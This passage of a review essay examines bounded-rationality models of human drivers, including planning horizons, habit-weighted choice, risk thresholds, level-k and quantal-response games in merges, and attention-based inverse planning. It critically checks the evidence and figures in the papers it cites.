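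They recorded one person following a car in a driving simulator, 30 times in each of nine scenarios. They cut the recordings into 12-second segments and gave each segment its own weights on features such as acceleration, following distance and speed relative to the car in front. For each segment, their algorithm tries horizons of two, three and four seconds:

1. It cuts the segment into pieces as long as the horizon, so a two-second horizon gives six pieces and a four-second horizon gives three.
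2. Starting from the recorded position, speed and acceleration at the beginning of each piece, it finds the smooth path with the lowest cost under the current weights.
3. It compares the features of these paths with those of the recording, adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats until the weights settle.
4. It keeps the horizon that leaves the smallest difference, along with its weights.

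The output is a probability and a distribution of weights for each horizon. To simulate the driver, the model draws a horizon and weights at random and plans over that horizon. On the 45 drives held back for testing, the root-mean-square error was 1.28 m/s for speed and 0.51 m/s² for acceleration. The probabilities of the three horizons differed between scenarios, which Ozkan and Ma take as evidence that the driver's mental resources vary over time.

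The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. In the one training segment illustrated, the predicted paths came close to the recording with all three horizons, so the remaining difference between predicted and recorded paths may be a poor guide to how far ahead the driver was looking. Matching the recording is also easier with the shorter horizons, because the predicted path restarts from the recorded one every two seconds instead of every four. Differences in horizon between scenarios may also reflect the traffic rather than the driver's thinking.

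Ozkan and Ma also do not report test errors for the same model with a fixed horizon, so readers cannot tell whether learning the horizon improved the predictions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Learning* (2021), by Ozkan, Rocque and Ma, had already described a model that draws its weights from a learned distribution.

### A short-sighted driver meets an automated car

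Wang, Fang and Zhang (2025), in *Heterogeneous Decision Making in Mixed Traffic*, study what such a driver means for an automated car nearby. Their driver plans a few steps ahead and then misses the best action by a random amount with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A mean other than zero is a systematic bias, such as always pressing the accelerator a little too hard. They prove that the driver's average loss is at most

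sMσ² + (s + λ)μ²,

where M is the number of actions, and s and λ depend on how steeply the reward changes with the action. Neither part shrinks as the driver has more encounters.

The proof limits the driver's planning horizon to a single step, so the formula can't show how much a driver would gain by looking further ahead.

The automated car in Wang and colleagues' model looks L steps ahead and uses a rough estimate for everything after that. A larger L makes the car less dependent on the estimate, but errors in predicting the driver accumulate. Wang and colleagues conclude that looking further ahead helps up to a point and then makes things worse. The trade-off is plausible, but with the parameter values they list for the plot, the error in their printed formula grows with every extra step. Going from one step to two reduces the error from the rough estimate by at most 2.5 points and increases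 the error from predicting the driver by more than 20. The car's predictions would have to be far more accurate for looking further ahead to help.

They also advise developers to work on predicting drivers before improving the car's long-run estimates. Halving the mean prediction error lowered the limit on the total loss from about 4,000 to 1,800, a fall of 55% (the paper gives 30%). Halving the error in the estimates lowered it only from 51.41 to 51.38. The starting points are so different that the two comparisons must use different settings, so we can't tell from them which improvement matters more. All these numbers come from formulas, with no data on human drivers.

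### Thinking as a cost

A fixed or random horizon limits how far ahead a driver plans but doesn't explain why they stop there. Ozkan and Ma build on resource rationality, the idea from cognitive science that people make good use of limited mental resources. On this view, a driver should think longer only if the better plan is worth the extra effort.

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, express this as a trade-off between reward and information. The driver starts with a default q, the probabilities with which they would act without thinking, and chooses new probabilities p to maximise

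Σ p(a)R(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) log[p(a)/q(a)].

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new probabilities and the default, so the penalty grows as the driver departs from habit. A high β reduces this penalty.

*Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) works through the solution. Because the probabilities have to add up to one, the best p is the one at which the slope is the same for every action. That makes log[p(a)/q(a)] equal to βR(a) plus a constant, which gives

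P(a) = q(a) exp(βR(a)) / Σ q(b) exp(βR(b)).

If the default q gives every option the same probability, it cancels out and leaves the standard model, noisy rationality, as the special case in which the driver has no habits. With any other default, a driver with β = 0 follows their habit rather than choosing at random.

With β = 1 and no habits, a driver who gets 3 points for overtaking the lorry and 2 for staying behind overtakes 73% of the time. If their default is to stay behind 90% of the time, they overtake only 23% of the time, even though they would prefer to overtake. Switching to overtaking every time would raise their average reward by 0.9 points but incur a penalty of 2.3 for departing from the default. Going from 10% to 23% raises the average reward by 0.13 points and incurs a penalty of only 0.07.

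This is a systematic bias, but a noisy-rationality model would treat it as a preference. An engineer who assumed β = 1 and no habits would conclude that staying behind is worth 1.2 points more than overtaking, when it is worth 1 point less. Time pressure could reveal the difference if it lowers β. A driver who really preferred to stay behind would do so less often, approaching 50% of the time, while a driver with the habit would do so more often, approaching 90%.

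Ortega and colleagues also describe a way of choosing that gives exactly these probabilities without comparing all the options. An option comes to mind with its default probability. The driver accepts it with probability exp(β(R − R*)), where R* is the reward of the best option, and otherwise waits for another to come to mind. In the example, the driver always accepts overtaking and accepts staying behind 37% of the time, so they consider 2.3 options on average. At β = 3, they accept staying behind less often and consider 6.9 options on average.

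This process also avoids the problem with near-copies. If a second way of overtaking splits the first one's default probability with it, the total chance of overtaking stays the same. The weakness is that the driver has to know R*, the value of the best option, before finding that option.

The information cost of choosing an action is infinite if the default gives that action zero probability, however good the action is. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) points out that this cost also ignores how close an action is to the usual ones. If a driver's default never exceeds 110 km/h, the cost is infinite for both 111 and 180 km/h. The Wasserstein distance avoids this by measuring how far probability has to move from the default.

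The hard part for driving is finding the default. In *Decision-Making Among Bounded Rational Agents*, Xu, Pushp and colleagues (2022) suggest that an aggressive driver's default might favour high speeds. However, they simulated groups of small aircraft swapping places and gave every aircraft a uniform default, so they tested the effect of β but not of habits. An aircraft with a lower β than the others took longer detours to avoid them, while one with a higher β flew almost straight and made the others move aside.

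### Acting only when something feels wrong

Herbert Simon called settling for a good enough option "satisficing." In driving, this usually means not adjusting the pedals or the wheel until some quantity moves outside an acceptable range. Kashifi (2025), in *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions*, traces one family of such models to Wiedemann's 1974 work. These models use limits on the distance to the car in front and its relative speed to divide driving into states, and the driver responds differently in each.

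Psychologists have proposed that drivers regulate how risky or difficult driving feels. In Ray Fuller's theory of risk allostasis, drivers adjust their speed and following distance to keep this feeling within an acceptable range, which depends on their abilities and motives. For example, a driver may drop back from the car in front when taking a phone call, or speed up when bored on an empty road.

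Several older theories assume that drivers aim for a particular level of risk or difficulty. Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, object that such drivers would constantly correct towards an ideal line, such as the centre of the lane, whereas real drivers drift within the lane. They prefer a theory by Näätänen and Summala in which drivers correct only when risk passes a threshold.

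The program lays a grid over the road. Each point has a penalty for whatever is there, such as a parked car, and a number for how strongly the driver believes they might end up there. The belief is strongest close to the car and spreads out as the driver goes faster or steers more sharply. Multiplying the two numbers at each point and adding up the products gives the perceived risk. The simulated driver tries to reach a desired speed while keeping that risk below a threshold.

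Kolekar and colleagues set the model's parameters using data from one volunteer, who drove a simulated track ten times normally and ten times fast. They then compared the model with published findings on seven kinds of situation, including curves, narrow lanes and oncoming traffic. It reproduced the main trends, such as people drifting more from side to side in wider lanes. This extra drift counts against a reward for staying near the centre line, but a reward that only penalised being close to the edge could also predict it.

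Engineers can also estimate the map of risk itself. Jensen, Luster and colleagues (2022), in *Mathematical Models of Human Drivers Using Artificial Risk Fields*, inferred it from how people avoided obstacles in a simulator. Their model was good at predicting drivers' paths up to 20 seconds ahead, but it couldn't account for how they sped up and slowed down.

### Inaction is not indifference

Suppose a driver accepts any headway, the time gap to the car in front, between 1 and 2.5 seconds, and corrects it only outside that range. Over a long drive, their headways are spread evenly across the range. Under noisy rationality, outcomes that occur equally often have equal rewards, so an engineer who assumes it would conclude that the driver doesn't care whether the gap is 1 second or 2.5.

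A driver who lets the gap drift may still care a good deal about it. Perhaps they would enjoy a 2-second gap 1 point more than a 1.2-second gap, but would lose 1.5 points to the effort of adjusting their speed. An automated car spares them that effort, so it should keep a 2-second gap when this person is a passenger. A forecast of the person's own driving should still include the drift.

The standard model can also get the edges of the range wrong. If the reward has a single ideal headway and penalizes the squared distance from it, the best fit has an ideal of 1.75 seconds and a penalty mild enough to match the spread. The model then predicts that the driver spends about 4% of the time closer than 1 second, though this driver never stays that close. A reward that is flat in the middle and steep at the sides would fix this, but it would still get the timing of corrections wrong. A satisficing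 driver holds the pedal still and then makes one clear correction, while a driver with new random errors at every moment keeps making small ones.

The data used in *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) show the first pattern. Nine pairs of people drove simulated cars toward a point where two roads merged, each person controlling only their own car's speed. They tended to hold one acceleration and then switch to another.

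### Estimating a threshold

Siebinga and colleagues gave each simulated driver two thresholds for the perceived probability of a collision. The driver makes a new plan when the risk rises above the upper threshold, or when it has stayed below the lower one long enough to return to normal driving. *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions* (2023), which sets out the framework for this model, explains that when two drivers interact, the one whose upper threshold is lower acts first. This reduces the risk for both, so the other driver can carry on and looks more aggressive.

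A threshold is hard to estimate because each encounter only narrows it down from one side. If a driver does nothing at a risk of 20% and acts at 30%, the upper threshold is somewhere in between. How hard the driver brakes doesn't narrow the range, because in this model the upper threshold controls only when the driver replans. If the other driver always acts first, the data may never provide an upper limit on the threshold. Small changes in a threshold also often leave the predicted behaviour unchanged, so gradient-based methods can get stuck. Siebinga and colleagues instead tried a grid of values for each person. They call this slow and imprecise, and expect it to become harder once drivers can steer.

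The fitted model matched many features of the 990 trials. It had 29 collisions and the people had 28, and the average gap at the merge was 4.8 metres for the model and 4.5 for the people. It also reproduced which member of a pair did more to avoid a collision. It was much worse at predicting how the gap varied between pairs and conditions, and it underestimated the effect of a speed difference on who went first.

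The researchers set the thresholds using the same trials as these comparisons, and they chose ten other parameters by hand. The task may also have encouraged satisficing, because participants were told to keep their starting speed while avoiding a collision, and the steering wheel vibrated when they departed from that speed. Drivers on a real slip road have no such reason to keep their starting speed.

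### Adapting to a harder task

Kashifi's model puts risk allostasis into a formula for car-following. It extends IDM+, a version of the widely used Intelligent Driver Model, which has one acceleration for an open road and another for following a car, and always uses the lower. Kashifi adds a third candidate, for a driver who finds the task too hard:

maximum acceleration × [1 − (vT/s)^k / (1 − d)].

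Here v is the speed, s is the distance to the car in front and T is the headway the driver wants, so vT/s rises above 1 when the driver is closer than they would like. The number d is the driver's sensitivity to risk, and k sets how abruptly they respond. At a steady speed under this rule, the headway is T/(1 − d)^(1/k). With the typical fitted values of d = 0.6 and k = 3, that is 36% longer than T. (Kashifi's own formula for steady driving leaves out k and would make it 150% longer, which is right only if k = 1.)

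Kashifi fitted both models to 22 people in a simulator, with and without a handheld phone conversation, and to 277 pairs of cars filmed on a California motorway. The typical errors in predicted distance on other drivers were:

| Data | IDM+ | With adaptation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, no phone | 3.63 m | 2.63 m | 28% |
| Simulator, on the phone | 3.21 m | 2.32 m | 28% |
| Motorway | 5.32 m | 4.81 m | 10% |

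The improvement on new drivers suggests that the benefit of the two extra parameters is not just overfitting, although the improvement was smallest on the real road. The evidence that these parameters measure adaptation to risk is weaker. The formula has no term for phone use, so Kashifi fitted the parameters separately for driving with and without the phone. Average sensitivity barely changed, from 0.59 without the phone to 0.60 with it, while the desired headway rose from 1.29 to 1.55 seconds. Most of the added caution therefore appears as a change in desired headway, which the model was supposed to explain.

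*Spatial-temporal risk field-based coupled dynamic-static driving risk assessment and trajectory planning* (2025) takes the theory for granted and calibrates a map of risk by assuming that drivers keep their risk between an upper and a lower limit. This is a practical way to set parameters, but the map can't then be used to test that assumption.

Kashifi's results also show that inaction can make a parameter hard to estimate. One participant kept closer to the car in front while on the phone, and the fitted model never switched to the adaptation rule during that drive. Kashifi describes this person as a risk-taker with a sensitivity of 0.51, but any lower value would have produced exactly the same simulated drive. The data therefore give only an upper limit on this driver's sensitivity.

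## How far do drivers think about what other drivers will do?

Most of the models so far treat other vehicles as part of the surroundings, with some chance of braking or yielding. But a driver joining a motorway and a driver already on it each try to predict the other, and each prediction depends on what the other driver expects. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations, where the result of one person's choice depends on another person's.

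### A merge as a game

Suppose that two cars will reach the end of a slip road at the same moment. The slip-road driver can go first or wait, and the motorway driver can yield or hold their speed. Here are some invented rewards, with the slip-road driver's first:

| | Motorway driver yields | Motorway driver holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| Slip-road driver goes | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |
| Slip-road driver waits | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

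The slip-road driver should go if the other driver yields and wait otherwise. They therefore can't use the table to choose until they have predicted what the other driver will do, and the other driver has the same problem.

The standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which neither driver could do better by changing only their own choice. In one equilibrium of this game, the slip-road driver goes and the other yields. In another, the slip-road driver waits and the other holds speed. In a third, each driver chooses at random, giving way 79% of the time, which makes the other driver equally well off with either choice.

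Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* that this requires every driver to choose perfectly and to understand how the other driver decides. When a game has several equilibria, the drivers must also expect the same one. If each expects the equilibrium in which they go first, both keep going and lose 10 points.

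### Reasoning in levels

Level-k models do not require drivers' expectations to agree. A level-0 driver follows a fixed rule without predicting what others will do. A level-1 driver assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and chooses the best response. A level-2 driver assumes that everyone else is at level 1, and so on.

Suppose that level-0 drivers carry on as if the other car weren't there. The first three levels are then:

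| Level | Expects the other driver to | On the slip road | On the motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (makes no prediction) | Goes | Holds speed |
| 1 | Press on | Waits | Yields |
| 2 | Give way | Goes | Holds speed |

A level-3 driver behaves like a level-1 driver, and higher levels keep alternating between level-2 and level-1 behaviour. When a level-1 driver meets a level-2 driver, the level-1 driver gives way and the other goes first. Two level-1 drivers both give way and waste time. Two level-2 drivers both go, although each made the best choice given what they expected the other to do.

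The level-0 rule determines how drivers at every higher level behave. If level-0 drivers always gave way, level-1 drivers would press on and level-2 drivers would give way, the reverse of the table. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021), in *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior*, list the usual rules, such as avoiding obstacles or choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome, and doubt that human drivers would limit themselves to such simple rules.

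Sarkar and colleagues give their level-0 drivers two styles. An accommodating driver waits as long as waiting is safe enough and otherwise proceeds, while a non-accommodating driver proceeds as long as proceeding is safe enough and otherwise waits. Each driver has a personal threshold for "safe enough", and a level-1 driver narrows down the other driver's threshold by watching what they do. After testing on two large sets of recorded driving, Sarkar and colleagues concluded that these richer rules suit level-0 drivers well.

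### Adding noise

Real drivers don't always make the best response to what they expect. In a quantal response, a driver predicts what the others will do, works out the expected reward of each action, and chooses an action with the probability given by the exponential formula of noisy rationality. In the quantal level-k model, drivers at every level above 0 choose this way, so a level-2 driver expects level-1 drivers to make mistakes.

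In a quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced, each driver responds noisily to the other's actual choice probabilities instead of reasoning to a set level. Drivers' predictions are therefore right on average, even though their choices are imperfect.

In the merge, if the other driver gives way with probability g, pressing on is worth 14g − 11 points more than giving way. A driver with rationality coefficient β therefore gives way with probability

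1 / (1 + exp(β(14g − 11))).

With β = 0.2, a level-1 driver, who expects the other driver never to give way (g = 0), gives way 90% of the time. A level-2 driver, who expects g = 0.9, gives way 42% of the time, and a level-3 driver 74%. The swings shrink at higher levels, and the rate converges to 62%, which is the quantal response equilibrium. With β = 1, the rate never converges. Drivers at odd levels almost always give way, while those at even levels above 0 do so about 5% of the time. The game then has three quantal response equilibria, so including noise in the model doesn't necessarily determine who goes first.

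To fit a quantal level-k model, an engineer estimates β and the share of drivers at each level, but normally chooses the level-0 rule rather than estimating it. A quantal response equilibrium needs only β. Either model can also have reward weights to learn. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) uses a quantal response equilibrium to jointly estimate the rewards of both drivers in a lane change. It assumes that each driver decides whether to cooperate based on what they see just beforehand.

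*Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (2020) cites work on games in general by James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown, in which models with levels of reasoning predicted people's behaviour better than quantal response equilibrium did when the players moved simultaneously.

### Four thousand road users at one intersection

A large test on real driving suggests the opposite. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020), in *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, used a drone to film a busy intersection in Waterloo, Canada. The recordings cover 3,649 vehicles and 264 pedestrians, with 43,765 decision points. For each turning vehicle, they set up a new game every second that covered the next five seconds. Drivers in the game choose a manoeuvre, such as turning or waiting for oncoming traffic, and then a trajectory to carry it out.

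Sarkar and Czarnecki compared 25 models from three families:

- **No prediction (10 models):** drivers judge each manoeuvre by either the best or the worst that could happen, and ignore what other drivers want.
- **Levels 0 and 1 (10 models):** some drivers behave as in the first family, and the rest respond to drivers of that kind.
- **Noisy equilibrium (5 models):** drivers aim for a Nash equilibrium, but may choose another manoeuvre, with a probability that falls exponentially with the reward they would lose.

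Unlike in quantal response equilibrium, drivers in the third family first find the equilibrium as if nobody made mistakes, then make mistakes themselves. In all three families, drivers choose trajectories without reasoning about other people's motives. Models within a family differ in how drivers judge trajectories and in how many of another car's possible trajectories they consider.

The best-fitting model combined noisy equilibrium with the assumption that drivers consider a typical trajectory and the extremes on either side of it. Sarkar and Czarnecki measured fit by the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. The noisy-equilibrium models also tended to have the highest values of β, meaning that drivers' actual manoeuvres were close to optimal under those models. To test prediction, the researchers fitted the models to 75% of the data and tested them on the rest,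 repeating this 30 times with different random splits. Noisy equilibrium again did better than the other two families, with one exception described below.

Drivers' choices in Waterloo centred more closely on equilibrium than on the best response to someone who isn't thinking. This counts against the view that drivers are best described as shallow reasoners, because their choices should centre on that best response if they stop after a step or two. The models with two levels fitted less well even though they used both levels, with about half the drivers at level 1.

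But none of the 25 models had a level-2 driver. In the merge above, a level-1 driver and a level-2 driver behave exactly as they would at an equilibrium, so a model with level-2 drivers might have done as well as the winning model. Drivers can also reach an equilibrium without predicting what anyone else will do, by following a learned rule such as "turning traffic gives way".

The scoring gives noisy equilibrium a further advantage. Sarkar and Czarnecki measure a driver's error from the equilibrium closest to what the driver did. In the merge, going and waiting each belong to an equilibrium, so neither choice by the slip-road driver would count as an error. Because the researchers estimate β from these errors, a game with several equilibria can produce a high β even if the model doesn't predict what anyone will do. The prediction test is fairer because a model that allows both choices must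 divide its probability between them.

The exception in that test shows how much the results depend on how the game is constructed. Noisy equilibrium was the best family of models, but the version in which drivers considered only one typical trajectory for each manoeuvre of another car was the worst of all 25 models. That version used the same theory of reasoning and differed only in which trajectories drivers imagined. Sarkar and Czarnecki also set the reward weights by hand, at 0.5 for respecting pedestrians and 0.25 each for making progress and keeping a distance from other vehicles. A driver who gives progress more weight will therefore appear to make mistakes.

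The situation mattered more than the choice of model. In one of the best-fitting models, the average β was 17 for drivers preparing to turn left and 760 for drivers in the middle of a right turn. For drivers on aggressive trajectories, a model with no prediction had the highest average β. Sarkar and colleagues later warned that a parameter like β can become a "catch-all" for indifference, conflicting aims and errors in the model.

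### Drivers who change level

The level models above give each driver one level for the whole encounter, but a driver may first assume that the other car will yield and then reconsider. Köprülü and Yıldız (2021) let drivers switch levels in *Act to Reason*. They first used reinforcement learning to train simulated drivers at levels 1, 2 and 3, each in traffic of drivers one level lower. They then trained another driver whose only decision, every half second, was which of the three levels to use.

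The setting was a motorway merge with a layout and typical speeds taken from NGSIM, the US collection of filmed traffic. Level-0 drivers braked when a collision was a few seconds away, and those on the slip road became more likely to try to merge as the lane ran out. Köprülü and Yıldız chose the reward by hand and counted how often each driver crashed:

| Driver | Traffic one level lower | Traffic of the same kind | Mixed traffic (levels 0 to 3) |
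|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1.5% | 20.7% | 37.1% |
| Level 2 | 2.3% | 6.9% | 3.9% |
| Level 3 | 2.8% | 4.7% | 6.1% |
| Changes level | | 1.2% | 1.5% |

The fixed-level drivers did worse against drivers at their own level, as in the merge, where two such drivers always clash. However, about 90% of the level-1 driver's crashes in mixed traffic were into the car in front, which looks more like poor car-following than a misjudged negotiation.

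Köprülü and Yıldız consider the switching driver more realistic because it crashes less, but they did not compare its behaviour with that of real drivers. Crashes in 1.2% of merges would still be far too many on a real motorway. The comparison also favours the switching driver because it trained in mixed traffic, while each of the others trained against a single level. A non-switching driver trained in mixed traffic might have done just as well.

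The switching driver picks a level from what it can see at that moment. It keeps no record of what the other cars have done, so it doesn't work out what each driver is like. A person might stop expecting another driver to yield after seeing them refuse twice, but this model leaves that out.

### Learning the level and the reward together

In both of these studies, the researchers wrote the reward themselves. Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, try to learn it from recorded traffic along with each driver's level. Their level-0 driver takes the highest immediate reward and treats other cars as stationary objects. The method alternates between two steps:

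1. Using the current reward weights, it calculates how a driver at each level would behave. It then applies Bayes' rule to each recorded action to update the probability that the driver is at that level.
2. It adjusts the weights to make the recorded actions more probable, averaging over the levels in proportion to those probabilities.

Suppose that a driver is at first equally likely to be level 1 or level 2, and that a level-1 driver would accelerate 20% of the time and a level-2 driver 60%. If the driver accelerates, the probability that they are level 2 rises to 75%. If they accelerate again half a second later, it rises to 90%.

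Tian and colleagues trained the method on 30 forced merges from INTERACTION, a collection of recorded traffic encounters, and tested it on another 15. They compared it with two alternatives. One assumed that every driver reasons one step deep. The other assigned leader and follower roles in advance and assumed that each driver knew the other's path.

| Model | Average distance from the real trajectories | Correct predictions of who yields |
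|---|---|---|
| Levels inferred | 10.86 | 93% |
| Everyone one step deep | 17.38 | 73% |
| Leader and follower | 24.02 | 60% |

These percentages match 14, 11 and 9 correct out of 15, so the advantage over the one-step model may be only three encounters. The method was also more flexible than those it was compared with, because a level could be chosen for each driver in each training encounter. A comparison with quantal response equilibrium would have been more informative after the Waterloo results, but Tian and colleagues didn't include one.

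They assume that a driver's level stays fixed during an encounter. But in the recordings, they noticed that drivers sometimes seemed to compete for the higher level at the start, which is closer to Köprülü and Yıldız's idea.

### A cut-in game where the reply doesn't matter

*Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026) applies a similar idea to cut-ins, where a driver moves into a small gap and may force the car behind to brake. The data come from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. A case counts if the gap in the next lane is between 1 and 4.5 seconds and the two cars' speeds differ by 2 to 20 mph for at least a second. The model predicts whether the driver will cut in within three seconds. There were 586,031 samples for training and 294,514 for testing, about 21.5% of them cut-ins.

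Song fitted four models with learned rewards and compared them with an earlier game model whose reward comes from physical formulas for following and braking:

| Model | Accuracy | Predicted cut-ins that were correct | Actual cut-ins that it caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current positions and speeds | 75.1% | 46.7% | 33.4% |
| With extra safety conditions | 76.4% | 51.0% | 24.0% |
| With recent history | 72.1% | 42.0% | 49.0% |
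| With simulated outcomes | 66.4% | 5.3% | 26.0% |
| Earlier physics-based model | 59.8% | 4.4% | 39.0% |

Always predicting that the driver will stay in lane would be right 78.5% of the time, more often than any of these models. Song reasonably replies that the training deliberately favoured catching cut-ins, and that accuracy is a poor measure when the dangerous event is the rarer one. If a model predicted cut-ins at random, 21.5% of those predictions would be correct, so the first three models are about twice as good as chance.

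The comparison with the earlier model is much less convincing because that model's figures can't all be right. With the stated mix, 1,000 cases would include 215 cut-ins, and the model would have correctly predicted 39% of them, or 84. If only 4.4% of its predicted cut-ins were correct, it must have predicted about 1,900 cut-ins in 1,000 cases. The figures for the model with simulated outcomes fail the same check.

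Song presents the models as a game with quantal responses, in which the driver predicts whether the car behind will yield. But in the three best models, cutting in has the same reward whether or not that car yields, so the prediction cancels out, leaving ordinary noisy rationality with a learned reward. The results show that a car's position, speed and recent history help to predict cut-ins, but they can't show whether drivers think about how the other driver will respond.

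The learned weights are hard to interpret as well. Song takes the large weights on safety when cutting in, and on comfort and efficiency when staying, as evidence of what drivers care about, but all three equal 2, the highest value the fitting procedure allowed. As usual, the weights also absorb β.

### Levels, rules and rewards can replace one another

Bias is hard to separate from reward in every model of choice, and models with levels add to the difficulty because drivers at different levels can make the same choice. Suppose an engineer sees the slip-road driver go first. With the rewards in the first table, this could be a level-0 driver who ignored the other car or a level-2 driver who expected it to yield. If the level-0 rule is instead to give way, it could be a level-1 driver. It could also be a level-1 driver under the original rule who expected the other car to hold its speed and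 would rather risk a near miss than wait. Only this last explanation requires an unusual taste for risk, so the engineer needs to know which explanation is right to build a car that drives the way this person likes.

Random errors can also explain behaviour that different levels of reasoning would explain. If drivers give way in 62% of merges, they may all be at the quantal response equilibrium with β = 0.2. Or they may make no mistakes, with 62% of them level-1 drivers, who give way, and 38% level-2 drivers, who don't. Telling these explanations apart requires watching the same drivers several times, but a camera over an intersection usually records each driver only once.

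The same confusion appears in the merges that Tian and colleagues studied. When their method inferred the drivers' levels of reasoning, it estimated that motorway drivers cared mostly about progress and comfort, while merging drivers balanced these against safety. When it assumed that everyone reasoned one step deep, it estimated from the same recordings that both groups cared mostly about safety and comfort. When it treated the drivers as leaders and followers, the motorway drivers' weights fell into one of two clusters, depending on where the search started. Tian and colleagues prefer the first result because it fits the intuition that drivers with priority leave safety to others, but nobody knows these drivers' true preferences. The method recovered the weights of simulated drivers well, but those drivers reasoned exactly as it assumed.

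A more flexible reward makes it harder to tell how far drivers think about what others will do. In Lian and colleagues' model of left turns, the turning driver has three possible accelerations and the oncoming driver has five. Each driver's weights on safety, efficiency and traffic rules can differ for every combination of accelerations, which gives 60 free parameters for the two drivers before counting β. Lian and colleagues report more realistic behaviour in simulation than with Nash equilibrium. But if a driver can care more about safety when braking than when accelerating, the weights can compensate for almost any mistake in the model of reasoning.

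Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pride and Prejudice*, set β to 1 in advance and assume that a driver changing lanes is at level 2 and the other driver at level 1. They then add rewards for signalling one's intentions and for probing the other driver's. These rewards reduced the prediction error for mandatory lane changes in NGSIM by up to 20% compared with a version that left out communication. Fixing β and the levels makes the reward weights easier to estimate, but the accuracy of the weights depends on those assumptions. For example, a driver who edges over the line to see whether the other car will brake may get no reward from probing and may instead be thinking further ahead than the model assumes.

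Rahmani and colleagues suggest that estimating the mix of levels from recorded traffic could give simulators a more realistic variety of drivers. Estimation would work best in situations where drivers at different levels act differently. One way to find such situations is to look for changes that affect only the other driver's rewards. Suppose a lorry is tailgating the motorway car, so that the car's driver would now lose 12 points by yielding. A level-0 driver on the slip road still goes, and a level-1 driver still waits. A level-2 driver realises that the motorway driver will no longer yield, and switches from going to waiting. However, a considerate driver might also wait, to spare the other driver from braking in front of a lorry.

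## What if the driver has not noticed or has misjudged something?

A driver can only predict what another road user will do after noticing them. Real drivers overlook cyclists, misjudge how far away a car is, and expect a loaded van to brake like an empty one. Several models assume that such a driver still chooses sensibly, but based on an incomplete or wrong mental picture of the road.

In noisy rationality, the driver works out the reward of each action from the real situation. In these models, they work it out from their picture m. The engineer can't see the picture, so the probability of an action is an average over the possible ones:

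P(a) = Σ P(m) × P(a | m), with P(a | m) ∝ exp(βR(a, m)).

R(a, m) is the reward that the driver would get from action a if the picture were accurate.

### A careful driver who looks careless

Suppose a driver is about to turn across a cycle lane. If the lane is clear, turning at once is worth 2 points more than waiting, but cutting in front of a cyclist subtracts 6 points. With β = 1, a driver who sees a cyclist coming turns 2% of the time, and one who hasn't seen the cyclist turns 88% of the time.

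If a parked van hides the lane, the driver turns 88% of the time whether or not a cyclist is there. An engineer who assumes the driver saw every cyclist will conclude that this driver doesn't mind cutting in front of one. A driver who misses 30% of cyclists through occasional lapses turns in front of 28% of them, and the engineer will estimate the driver's aversion to doing so at about 3 points instead of 6.

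The mistake matters most when the car acts on the driver's behalf, because this person would be horrified to be a passenger in a car that cut in front of cyclists. A warning would help them when they are driving, but it would do little for someone who really was indifferent.

### Choosing what to keep in mind

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, try to infer from people's driving which kinds of object they tend to overlook. They build on value-guided construal, a theory of planning in which people keep in mind only the details that are worth the effort. A construal is the simplified picture that results. The model has four steps:

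1. The driver's construal C is a set of objects, such as one cyclist and one parked car. The driver takes the best action as if nothing else were on the road.
2. Each construal has a value V(C), the reward the driver would really get by acting on it. Its cost |C| is one point for each object in it.
3. A bias λ for each kind of object raises or lowers the chance of including it. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that someone who has mostly driven in southern California may have a bias towards ignoring ice.
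4. The driver draws a construal at random, with probability proportional to exp(V(C) − |C| + Σ λᵢnᵢ(C)), where nᵢ(C) is the number of objects of kind i in the construal.

At the junction, suppose there is also a parked car across the road that makes no difference to the turn. The driver has four possible construals:

| Objects in mind | Action | Value less cost | Probability with no bias | Probability with a bias of −3 for cyclists |
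|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Turns | −4 | 3% | 37% |
| Cyclist | Waits | −1 | 70% | 37% |
| Parked car | Turns | −5 | 1% | 13% |
| Both | Waits | −2 | 26% | 13% |

With no bias, the driver notices the cyclist 95% of the time. A bias of −3 brings this down to 50%.

To estimate the biases, the engineer works backwards. The probability of a recorded drive is

P(drive | λ) = Σ P(C | λ) × Π P(aₜ | sₜ, C),

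where the sum runs over every possible construal and the product over every action aₜ in the drive, with sₜ the situation at that moment. The best estimate is the λ that makes all the recorded drives together most probable. If the driver turned in front of five cyclists out of ten, the estimate would be −3.

### Evidence from mazes

The evidence that people simplify in this way comes from experiments on planning rather than driving. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) asked 161 people to steer a dot through 12 mazes, each with a different arrangement of seven obstacles. Afterwards, people rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They tended to report more awareness of the obstacles that value-guided construal predicted they would keep in mind.

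People might instead notice whatever is near their path, so Ho and colleagues designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best path but still important for choosing it. In a test with 78 people, they compared value-guided construal with ten other predictors of what people remembered, including simpler planning methods and visual cues. Removing value-guided construal from the combined model worsened the fit more than removing any other predictor.

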